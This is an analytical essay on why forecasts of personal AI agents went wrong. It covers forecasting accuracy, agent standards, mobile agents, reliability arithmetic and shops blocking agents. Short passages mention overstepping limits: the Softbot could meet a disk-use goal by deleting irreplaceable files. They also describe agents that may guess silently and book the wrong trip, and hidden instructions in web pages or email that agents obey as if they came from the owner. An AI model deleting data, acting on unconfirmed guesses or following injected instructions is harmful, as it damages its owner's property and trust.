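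He presented his estimate of ten years as a guess, based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me". He had once started too early himself, when he worked at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, years before there was a language model to build it on. The agent learned by trial and error, and random clicking almost never earned it a reward.

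By December, two months later, Karpathy was leaving about 80% of his coding to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In November he had still written about 80% of his code by hand. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying the following February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He still warned people to watch agents closely, because they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. He also noticed that he was slowly losing his ability to write code by hand, a loss similar to the one Maes had been willing to accept in not understanding cars.

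Karpathy's forecast is still unresolved, although The Decoder treats this as a complete reversal. In the October interview he had also called the early coding agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day, but he expected an agent that could replace an employee to take ten years. Willison (2025) drew the same distinction, agreeing that human replacements would not arrive in 2025 but pointing out that good coding agents already had. In November 2026 no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If one does by the end of 2028, and such a model counts as an intern, Karpathy's lag ratio will be about 0.3. He did underestimate how quickly agents would progress on one important part of the problem, despite using coding agents daily.

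### Canceled projects

On June 25, 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor control of risks. It thought most projects were early experiments driven by hype.

Gartner still expected the use of agents to grow. In the same announcement, it forecast that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024, and that a third of business software would include them. In predicting that 40% of agent projects would be canceled, Gartner may only have been expecting them to fare like other AI projects. Earlier in 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the average organization in its survey had scrapped 46% of its trial AI projects before they went into use.

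With more than half of the forecast period gone, the best-known figure supporting the forecast comes from KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories. It found that 49% of organizations had delayed or scaled back agents when the costs began to outweigh the benefits. According to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026), 24% had scaled back or narrowed a deployment and 25% had delayed or paused one. Another 22% had questioned a deployment but gone ahead.

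These are not cancellations, and KPMG counted organizations instead of projects. Suppose 100 companies have ten agent projects each and 49 of them pause or shrink a single one. KPMG's figure would be 49%, but the share of projects affected would be:

49 ÷ (100 × 10) = 4.9%

If the same 49 companies had cut everything, the share would be 49%. The survey is compatible with both.

In a survey of 2,527 decision makers by Sinch (2026), 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after a governance failure. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature safeguards, perhaps because they were better at noticing failures. But these figures again count companies with at least one such case, and Sinch sells communications services to the businesses it surveyed.

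In 2026 Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the original forecast, saw companies becoming more eager to put agents into regular use, but expected agents without a clear benefit to be hard to keep going (ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026)). DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) reported that Gartner still used the 40% figure at a conference in Japan that August. The forecast is plausible, but it will be hard to score without a count of projects, and it concerns company software much more than agents that work for one person.

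### Careful forecasters who expected too little

Professional forecasters made the largest errors on the cautious side. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to have its forecasters predict scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters, who could win money for accuracy, expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3% just before that deadline.

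They had expected a score of about 52% by mid-2025. Counting Minerva's result as close enough, progress that they thought would take 46 months took ten:

10 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.22

The forecasts were also too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but only by about 10 points. They were slightly too optimistic on a test of whether models could recognize deliberately distorted images. So the forecasters mostly failed to foresee what larger language models could do with mathematics, rather than underestimating AI in general.

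The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much bigger exercise from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts in subjects such as AI and biology. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another, and revised their numbers. In September 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due. The table shows how likely the two groups had thought the results that actually occurred on four AI questions:

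| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030, so their lag ratios are about 0.2 (3 ÷ 13) and 0.4 (3 ÷ 8).

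The experts did better on these questions, but neither group was clearly more accurate over all the questions that had come due. Both had been too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen made with clean power, so a cautious temperament does not explain the AI results. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The four AI results share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are best counted as one large surprise instead of four.

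Another of the institute's studies found a similar error more recently. Researchers asked specialists in biological risks when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The typical answer was after 2030, but results published in April 2025 suggested that a model had already done it.

Forecasts of test scores had been too low in 2022, but by 2025 forecasters who followed AI closely were no longer consistently too cautious. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated how well models would do on SWE-bench Verified that year, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

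### METR's trend

METR measures progress in a way that is easier to relate to actual work. In March 2025 it published results for 170 tasks, most of them in software, which it had also given to skilled people to see how long they took. For each AI model it then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a one-half chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of 59 minutes, so it could be expected to complete about half of the tasks that took a person an hour.

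METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, models would be able to do month-long software tasks at some point between late 2028 and early 2031. It also noted that the recent pace looked faster, closer to a doubling every four months. Starting both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gives the following comparison, in hours:

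| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 14.5 at first |

The seven-month trend implied that reaching a horizon of 4.8 hours would take 16 months. It took nine, a lag ratio of about 0.6. The faster trend was almost exactly right for 2025, and in January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. The last row is much less certain. METR gave a range of 6 to 98 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too few long tasks that the model could not do.

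Anyone who extended METR's main trend would have been too cautious, but far less so than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022. Extending the trend is also an explicit method, which could have been corrected.

### Are test scores fair evidence about personal agents?

The MATH result in 2022 was an important sign for everyday software, even though nobody needs an agent to solve competition geometry problems. The same kind of model was soon answering email and operating a browser. Test scores have been reasonable evidence that agents would become capable of more, but much weaker evidence of when people could rely on them.

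Time horizons usually refer to a success rate of 50%, but a traveler would want an agent to book the right flight far more than 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from nearly five hours at a 50% success rate to 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, had a slightly longer horizon of 32 minutes at 80%, although its 50% horizon was only 2.7 hours. Later models have longer horizons at both success rates.

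The kind of task matters just as much. In July 2025 METR compared several fields and found that horizons for operating a computer by sight, with a pointer and a keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, though they were growing at a similar rate. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6. With a doubling every four to seven months, agents that click through websites would trail coding agents by:

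5.3 × 4 ≈ 21 months, to 6.6 × 7 ≈ 46 months

This calculation is rough, but a delay of two to four years would explain a good part of the gap between programmers' agents and everyone else's. It also suggests that forecasters should look at tests of computer use, such as OSWorld, before tests of mathematics or coding.

Even then, a program usually has to do the grading, and it can't check everything an owner cares about. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its work passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR examined was ready to use as is. Some of it, for example, lacked documentation or was untidily written. Similarly, an agent that books a hotel for the right night, city and price can still disappoint its owner, and a test that checks only whether a booking was completed would count it as a success.

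In 1997, Shneiderman closed by asking for reports on "real users doing real tasks". For personal agents, that would mean recording how often the owner had to step in, how much time the owner saved after checking the result, and how much damage the worst mistake did. Epoch AI's trials come fairly close to this for office work, but comparable measurements of household errands are still scarce.

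## Why the technology that worked was not the one expected

In the 1990s, researchers expected a program that booked trips to exchange formal messages with the programs of airlines and hotels. Agents in 2026 mostly read web pages made for people and click the buttons. Nwana and Ndumu listed six obstacles to the formal design: finding services, a common message language, shared definitions, old computer systems, planning the trip, and monitoring it. Researchers expected to deal with these separately and largely by hand. Hardly anyone had planned for several of them to be avoided at once by software that had learned to understand ordinary language.

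### Frankfurt to Dublin in seven messages

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body with 56 members at the start of 2000, wrote a specification for a personal travel assistant (FIPA, 2000). In its example, an agent books a flight from Frankfurt to Dublin through a conversation with other agents. It asks a directory for travel brokers and gets two names. It asks one broker about flights, but the broker refuses because Germany has two cities named Frankfurt. The agent repeats the question with the full name, Frankfurt am Main. The broker then offers a Lufthansa flight, and the agent reserves it.

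The exchange takes only seven messages, but people would have had to do a lot of work first. Somebody would have had to run the directory, and every broker would have had to register with it. FIPA did not require the directory to check that a broker still existed. Nwana and Ndumu complained that an agent in such a system would keep using the few services on its list, although its owner would expect it to find cheaper ones.

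The programs also needed a common message language in which each message had a type, such as a request or a refusal. Nwana and Ndumu took part in FIPA's work on one such language but thought it was still ambiguous. They needed only a few of the message types for their own demonstrations and wondered how anyone would test whether an agent followed the standard.

The programs also had to agree on what the words in a message meant. "First leg" has a clear meaning in a travel plan but could mean something else in another context. Programs therefore needed a shared set of definitions, called an ontology, and FIPA's travel ontology did not yet cover hotels. Nwana and Ndumu thought this ontology problem was perhaps the main obstacle, and that most researchers were avoiding it. To illustrate the difficulty, they asked readers to imagine getting the car industry to agree on a formal description of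 cars.

Formal definitions did not prevent mistakes, either. In the international country codes that FIPA lists among its references, GE is Georgia and FR is France, yet the agent in FIPA's example requests a flight from Frankfurt, GE, to Dublin, FR. The latest departure date is in the nineteenth month of 1997. The broker objects only to Frankfurt, and when it later recommends Dublin's botanic gardens, it places them in IR, which is Iran. Some of these errors may be deliberate, because FIPA warned that much of the specification was inconsistent on purpose, to imitate the habits of different companies.

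Airlines kept their flight data in old databases that could not exchange messages with agents. A programmer could rewrite the database software, which was expensive, or write a translator. If the fares were on a web page, someone had to write a "wrapper", a program that picked the price out of the page's formatting and could easily break when the layout changed. FIPA hoped that one company would maintain each wrapper for everybody.

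Planning was the exception. Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers were handling it adequately, mostly by borrowing established methods from artificial intelligence.

The earlier problems arose again in monitoring. A wrapper could report that a fare had fallen from $400 to $250, as in another of FIPA's examples, but news of an airport strike is written in ordinary sentences. Nwana and Ndumu thought agents would need ontologies rich enough to represent whatever the news described.

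### What the Softbot's programmers had to write

The Internet Softbot shows how much work this took in a program that actually ran. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, reproduce the description their group wrote for netfind, a service that looked up people's computer accounts. In simplified form, it contains two lists:

- **Needed beforehand:** the person's first name, last name, and either city or institution
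- **Known afterwards:** the person's user name and computer

The Softbot's planner combined such descriptions. If a user wanted the email address of David McAllester, a computer scientist, and the Softbot did not have his institution, it would look for another service that could supply it. It would search a bibliographic database for one of his technical reports, read off the institution and pass it to netfind.

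The Softbot was flexible, but only within what its programmers had written down. If it could not find a graduate student's phone number, it looked for an office-mate's instead, because it had a rule that office-mates share a telephone. Whenever a new service appeared, the programmers had to write a logical model of it and rules about when to use it. According to Etzioni and Weld, these models and the related background information took up about 30% of the Softbot's code, more than the planner's 25%. For a trip, the programmers would have needed to model every airline, hotel and railway service, and to correct each model whenever the service changed.

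In return, the Softbot had a provably sound planning method, which language-model agents lack. Any plan it produced would reach the goal as long as the descriptions were correct. Etzioni and Weld warned that this did not make it safe. It could meet a goal of bringing disk use below 90%, for example, by deleting irreplaceable files.

### The same trip with a language model

A traveler in 2026 can type the Frankfurt request into an agent that operates a browser. The agent needs no special message language because it can read the airline's page in English or German. If the airline moves the price elsewhere on the page, the agent can usually still find it, so nobody has to repair a wrapper.

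The ontology problem has nearly disappeared too. A language model can tell from context what "first leg" means, and it would almost certainly look for Dublin in Ireland, whatever the country code. It would also choose Frankfurt am Main, since the other Frankfurt has no major airport. But FIPA's broker stopped when a name was ambiguous, while a language-model agent may guess without mentioning it and, if the guess is wrong, make a valid booking for the wrong trip.

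Agents can now find services much more easily. Search engines cover nearly every airline and hotel without requiring them to register with a directory of agents. But an agent still has to judge which sites are reliable, and sellers can influence its choice by rewording their descriptions.

Airlines did most of the work of making their old systems accessible when they built websites on top of their databases so that people could book flights. Agents can now use the same sites, where the difficulty is getting past logins and payment pages rather than translating requests for the old systems.

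Planning now looks harder than Nwana and Ndumu thought, because agents often find what they need and then fail to complete the job. The Softbot could plan reliably but could use only a few services, while a language-model agent can attempt to use almost any service but may lose a requirement halfway through, such as a traveler's need to arrive before noon.

Monitoring a trip is partly solved. An agent can easily interpret a report of a strike. But it has to keep running until the trip is over, which many agents still don't do, and it needs its owner's permission to rebook.

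Agents that understand ordinary language also have a problem that was not on the 1999 list. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its owner. The Softbot was largely immune because it could not understand the text.

### The schema fallacy

Nielsen calls the mistake behind the older designs the "schema fallacy", the belief that computers can act intelligently only on information that people have first structured for them. He admits to making it himself. In 1993 he blamed the lack of high-level standards for exchanging data, and in 1996 he and Gentner wanted documents to carry standardized attributes such as author and topic. Language models instead learned from huge amounts of text that nobody had labeled for the purpose. Nielsen thinks most of his 30-year timing error came from leaving machine learning out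 of both papers.

This describes the mistake well, but it makes the people of the time sound more naive than they were. Machine learning was well known, and Maes's mail agent used it. Researchers at the University of Washington also built a program that could look up someone whose details it already had in an unfamiliar staff directory, recognize the phone number in the result, and guess that the same position always held a phone number. But no one had a model trained on an enormous quantity of text, or computers powerful enough to train one.

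Etzioni and Weld wrote in 1995 that machine-readable labels would be crucial "until full natural language processing is a reality". They were betting that labeling the web would be quicker than teaching computers to read it. The bet was reasonable, since programs could not reliably understand ordinary requests until 2022. It failed because labeling was slow too, as the record of the Semantic Web shows.

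### Standards after all

The industry went back to writing standards soon after language models arrived, and Nielsen's account has to explain why. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 2,500 contributors since then. MCP originally connected an AI program to another program on the same computer. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes a revision planned for July 2026 that would remove the need for a lasting connection between the two programs, a change that suits services running on many computers at once.

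A company that offers a service through MCP publishes a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal list of inputs. A tool for finding flights might require two airports and a date. This resembles the Softbot's description of netfind, except that the Softbot's programmers had to state in logic what would be true after the service ran. With MCP, a sentence in English can convey most of that information. If one airline's tool takes an "origin" and another's takes a "from_city", the model can match the two, so nobody has to write an ontology to connect them.

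Nielsen concludes that the old enthusiasm for standards was premature and aimed at the wrong layer. MCP is fairly good evidence for this, because it leaves the model to work out what a flight or a fare is. Timing also mattered. In 1999 an airline had little reason to publish messages for agents that hardly existed, but by 2024 models could already use a new tool as soon as a company described it.

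But structured information matters more than the phrase "schema fallacy" suggests. Every flight booking ends up as an exact flight number, date and passenger name in an airline's database. Restaurant reservations, among the most dependable errands for agents so far, go through booking companies whose systems specify exactly what a reservation must contain. Nielsen is right that computers can understand information that people haven't structured, but that doesn't mean they can act on it reliably without any structure.

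### Why agents did not need to travel

A mobile agent is a program that pauses on one computer, moves with its data across the network to another, and resumes where it left off. General Magic's paper *Mobile Agents* explains the idea and describes an electronic marketplace that both agents and people could enter. FIPA later imagined a German traveler whose agent moved to Korea to arrange hotels and meetings, went on to Japan to do the same, and came home with the schedule. The point was to avoid long-distance connections, which were slow and expensive.

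Kotz and Gray, two researchers at Dartmouth College, made the boldest forecast. In *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet* (1999), they thought that "within a few years" nearly all major internet sites would be able and willing to host mobile code or mobile agents. They expected the network's main lines to become extremely fast while most people's own connections stayed between 128 kilobits and 1 megabit per second, so it would make sense to send a program to the data and bring back only the answer. They acknowledged that no single application really needed mobile agents, but argued that one general method would make a range of applications easier to write.

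Airline sites still do not host travelers' agents, 27 years after the forecast that they would within "a few years." If that meant five years, the lag ratio (the actual wait divided by the predicted one) is at least 27 ÷ 5, or 5.4. By 2000, a list of mobile agent systems had 72 entries, or about one new system a month since 1994. Yet *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) found virtually no real-world applications.

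One reason was that travel could increase the traffic it was supposed to save. Suppose an agent visits ten airlines and collects 20 kilobytes of results at each. It leaves the first with 20 kilobytes and the second with 40, and it returns home with 200. The network has to carry:

20 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1,100 kilobytes

Ten separate requests would return the same results using 200 kilobytes of data, plus a small amount for the requests. The network would also have to send the mobile agent's code 11 times. An agent that kept only the cheapest fare would avoid the growing load of results. Carzaniga and colleagues thought mobile agents had real advantages in a few jobs of that kind, such as finding the busiest connection in a large network.

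Security was an even bigger problem. An agent might need its owner's secret key to sign a contract or pay for a ticket, and it could not hide the key from the computer it was visiting. *Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 2004) lists this among ten reasons why the technology failed. The host computer could also change the agent's instructions, and the agent would then carry them out in its owner's name. Every site would have needed special software to receive agents, and that software could have helped computer worms spread.

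Meanwhile, simpler methods did the same jobs. Search engines collected the web's pages in advance, so nobody had to send out a program to find them. Code does move around the internet constantly, but mostly toward the user rather than away. When someone opens an airline's page, the airline sends a small program to the browser, where it checks dates or redraws a seating plan. In *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002) had already advised the field to give more attention to all kinds of mobile code.

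Kotz and Gray were right that better-connected computers would do much of the work for small devices. They described "proxy" sites that would do this work, but only as a step toward mobile agents. OpenAI's dots work much like those proxies and don't need to move to the airline's computer.

Some researchers doubted early on that agents needed to move between computers. In 1995, Etzioni and Weld wrote that they saw no reason for their agent, the Softbot, to be mobile, since it could already reach other computers from its own, and moving might expose its user's goals and preferences. In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu called mobile agents a solution with no clear problem.

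### Predicted and actual form

The table scores the five main predictions from all the periods about what form agents would take. It covers only agents that work for one person, because some of these designs did better inside companies.

| Prediction | Made by | Usual form in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents travel between computers | General Magic, 1994; Kotz and Gray, 1999; FIPA, 2000 | They stay on one computer and use services from there | Wrong |
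| Agents have faces | Negroponte, 1989; Maes, early 1990s; Kurzweil, 1999 | Text or a voice, though OpenAI's dots are cartoon characters | Wrong so far |
| Agents learn by watching their owners | Maes, 1994 | They start with a model trained on other people's text, then use instructions and saved notes | Partly right |
| Agents bargain with one another in markets | MIT's Kasbah project, 1996; FIPA, 2000 | They mostly take the listed price | Wrong so far |
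| People give instructions in natural language | Apple's film, 1987; Hermans, 1996; Kurzweil, 1999 | People type or speak their requests | Right |

Maes's prediction that agents would learn from their users is the hardest to judge. Recommendation systems and spam filters learn from people's behavior, and some agents now learn their owners' preferences. But Maes's mail agent had to see many examples before it was useful. A language-model agent can sort mail on its first day because its model has already learned from text by millions of other people, and what it learns from its owner adds fairly little.

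The bargaining agents would have needed sellers to take part. In FIPA's example, an airline with 100 empty seats offers them to travelers' agents at 100 each. Nobody bids, so it lowers the price to 90, and one agent buys 20 seats. It then tries 85, and continues until it sells the remaining seats or reaches its minimum price. In practice, airlines' own software adjusts fares to demand, and travelers can only accept or decline them. An airline has little to gain from haggling with every customer's agent, although this could change if agents come to control a large share of bookings.

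Etzioni and Weld thought an agent could make the internet's complexity disappear either by hiding the details (abstraction) or by giving the user an entertaining character to look at (distraction). They expected abstraction to win for agents that find information, and so far it has.

Nielsen suggests that predictions about human needs hold up better than predictions about particular technologies. Natural language fits his rule, since it lets people ask for things without learning anything new. Predictions that agents would have faces do not fit it well, because the people who made them also thought they were describing what users wanted. In 1997 the best evidence was against natural language, because the products that had used it had failed.

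### What a change of method means for a date

A forecast that agents will book trips by 2005 predicts both what agents will do and when they will do it. The date usually depends on an assumption about which method will work. If that method fails and a different one succeeds later, the forecaster was right about what agents would do but had little basis for the date. This would be true even if the new method had happened to arrive in 2005.

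Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that in 1995 a forecaster saw a 70% chance that shared standards would let agents book trips by 2005. If the standards failed, there was still a 5% chance that something else would work by then. The total was:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 71.5%

Once it became clear that the standards were failing, forecasters should have lowered their estimates for 2005 much more than their estimates for 2035. The forecast for 2005 should have dropped to about 5%, but the chance that some other method would work by 2035 might still have been 60%.

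Nwana and Ndumu came close to this view in 1999. They were gloomy about the methods, but they still expected the field to mature and its promises to come true gradually. They were right about the long wait, though the last part of the change was fairly sudden.

A forecast date is more credible if it depends on something that many different methods would need. Kurzweil based his forecasts largely on the growth of computing power, and language models turned out to need huge amounts of it. Computers that could hold a natural conversation came only five years after the date he gave. This is a single case, and his forecasts about transactions were much less accurate.

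Any failed forecast could be defended by saying that another method may turn up, though, so there should be a reason to expect the result that doesn't depend on the method. The forecast that software would book trips had such a reason, because people had paid travel agents and relied on secretaries to make bookings long before computers could help. The forecast of mobile agents had none, because traveling between computers was only a method, and there was no reason to want it once ordinary requests could fetch the same fares.

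The same check works on current forecasts. Someone who expects agents to make most bookings by 2030 may be assuming that agents will learn to use ordinary websites without mistakes, or that airlines and hotels will give them direct connections. The first depends mainly on better models, and the second on thousands of companies deciding that the connections are worth providing. A forecaster who gives one date for both should explain why both would take the same time.

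## Why use lagged behind demonstrations

A demonstration succeeds if the agent does the job once, but people will rely on an agent only if it does the job nearly every time. Forecasters who had seen a working prototype often assumed little work remained. They also tended to overlook how much effort it takes to delegate a small job, whether shops would let agents in, and who would pay for the mistakes.

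### Twenty steps in a row

Booking a trip might take an agent 20 steps, such as entering a date or choosing a fare. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance that the whole booking succeeds is:

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting a 20-step trip entirely right. At 95% per step, it gets most trips wrong, though it still looks excellent to anyone who watches only a few steps.

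A company filming a demonstration can try again if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 36% of the time, three attempts give a 74% chance of at least one perfect take (1 − 0.64³). But a customer who uses it to book three trips has only about a 5% chance that all three will be right (0.36³). Apple ran into this problem with its delayed Siri upgrade.

Self-correction can make a big difference. An agent that immediately repaired four out of every five errors would turn a 95% success rate per step into 99%, and its 20-step trips would succeed 82% of the time. Agents are not that good at it yet. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and science tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and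 in 38.5% they never noticed that anything was wrong. If agents recovered equally often when booking a trip, the success rate would be:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.305 ≈ 55%

Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Agents fixing software often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because a failed test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents doing other terminal tasks were more likely to notice a mistake but got stuck without that kind of help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also finds that self-correction works better when an agent doesn't have to rely on its judgment alone. In one comparison it cites, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder to spot. Travel sites give agents very little external feedback.

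The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) blames such clustering for its finding that reliability falls faster than expected as tasks get longer. But clustering alone should make flawless runs more common, not less. Suppose 5% of all steps are wrong, and an error makes the next step 12 times as likely to be wrong. The error rate after a correct step is then:

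0.05 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.05) ≈ 3.2%

At that rate, about 52% of 20-step runs contain no mistake, compared with 36% if errors are independent. The faster decline must have another cause, such as errors becoming more frequent late in a task. Clustering does explain why so few runs recover after a mistake.

Forecasters who watch test scores can easily miss how unreliable agents are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Its tests included whether an agent got the same result when it repeated a task and whether it could handle a change of wording. An agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but fails at "end my plan" may do well on a test that uses only the first phrase.

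### When delegating is more work

Even a fairly dependable agent can waste its owner's time, because the owner has to explain the job, check the result and deal with any failures. The gain from delegating is:

time to do the job oneself − time to instruct − time to check − (chance of failure × time lost to a failure)

Suppose a job takes ten minutes by hand. It takes one minute to instruct the agent and two to check its work, and there is a 10% chance of a failure that costs 40 minutes. The owner gains three minutes on average:

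10 − 1 − 2 − (0.10 × 40) = 3

For a job that takes three minutes by hand, the same agent loses its owner four minutes:

3 − 1 − 2 − (0.10 × 40) = −4

The ten-minute job stops being worth delegating once the failure rate passes 17.5%. The three-minute job isn't worth delegating even to a perfect agent, because instructing the agent and checking its work take three minutes. Many errands in old forecasts are about this short, such as reserving a table. Arranging a meeting also became this short once people could send a link to their free times.

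Hermans came close to identifying the problem when he listed two open research questions: whether agents could reduce people's workload and whether people wanted them at all. But he still predicted when large numbers of people would be using them.

Repetition helps, because an owner can give the instructions once. Suppose someone places the same three-minute grocery order 50 times a year, which takes 150 minutes by hand. Setting up an agent takes ten minutes, checking each order takes one, and 2% of orders go wrong at a cost of 40 minutes each. The total is:

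10 + 50 × (1 + 0.02 × 40) = 100 minutes

The agent saves 50 minutes a year, which may explain why printers were ordering ink automatically long before any agent could book a holiday. With a 10% failure rate, the same arrangement would take 260 minutes.

Checking an agent's work is hard to automate. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. A small model they trained for this did better. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on one set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This helps programmers, who can discard the other attempts, but not travelers buying nonrefundable tickets. An agent could, however, prepare several itineraries before paying for any of them.

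People also have reasons besides saving time to use an agent. Some will delegate a job because they hate it or because a disability makes it difficult, and an agent that finds a fare $100 cheaper may be worth ten minutes of checking. But in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most frequent concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying its output.

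### Shops that turn agents away

In 1995 Andersen Consulting released a shopping agent called BargainFinder. A shopper entered the name and artist of a music CD, and the agent looked up its price at several online stores, according to Crowston and MacInnes's *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*. Some of the stores blocked the agent.

Some stores had an understandable reason to resist BargainFinder. A store might have good reviews, helpful recommendations or fast delivery, but BargainFinder's users would mostly see that another store charged a dollar less. A store that was cheapest for at least some CDs had more to gain from being included. Not every seller resisted, and many computer dealers cooperated with a similar agent called uVision. BargainFinder soon disappeared. Many of the price-comparison sites that followed worked partly for the shops, which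 kept the shops happy.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began in much the same way. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud. It won an injunction on March 9, 2026, but an appeals court put the order on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

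On August 4 the appeals court threw out the injunction. The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops there. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back instructions about where to go next, and Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). On September 10 the court rejected another Amazon request to keep Perplexity out.

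The ruling covers only federal and Californian laws against hacking, as the law firm Cooley points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Cooley adds that an agent might be treated differently if its maker's computers contacted the website directly. That could matter a great deal for OpenAI's dots, because each has its own computer in the cloud. The court also left Amazon free to argue that agents break its terms of service.

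On September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. According to a headline in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

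Some of these objections are reasonable, since any shop would want to know whether a program is using a customer's account. But Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It sells advertising that an agent can ignore, and it has its own shopping assistant. It also complained that Muse bypasses the personalized parts of its pages. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

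In 1995, a store could easily recognize and refuse BargainFinder's requests because they came from one company's computers. Comet's requests are harder to block because they come from the shopper's own browser. But Amazon is far more important to American shoppers than any CD store was, and an agent that can't look there can't reliably find the best price. The panel that expected a quarter of computer users to let agents buy for them by 2000 was asked about buyers, but its forecast also depended on sellers, who had their own reasons to refuse agents.

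### Trust, liability and hidden instructions

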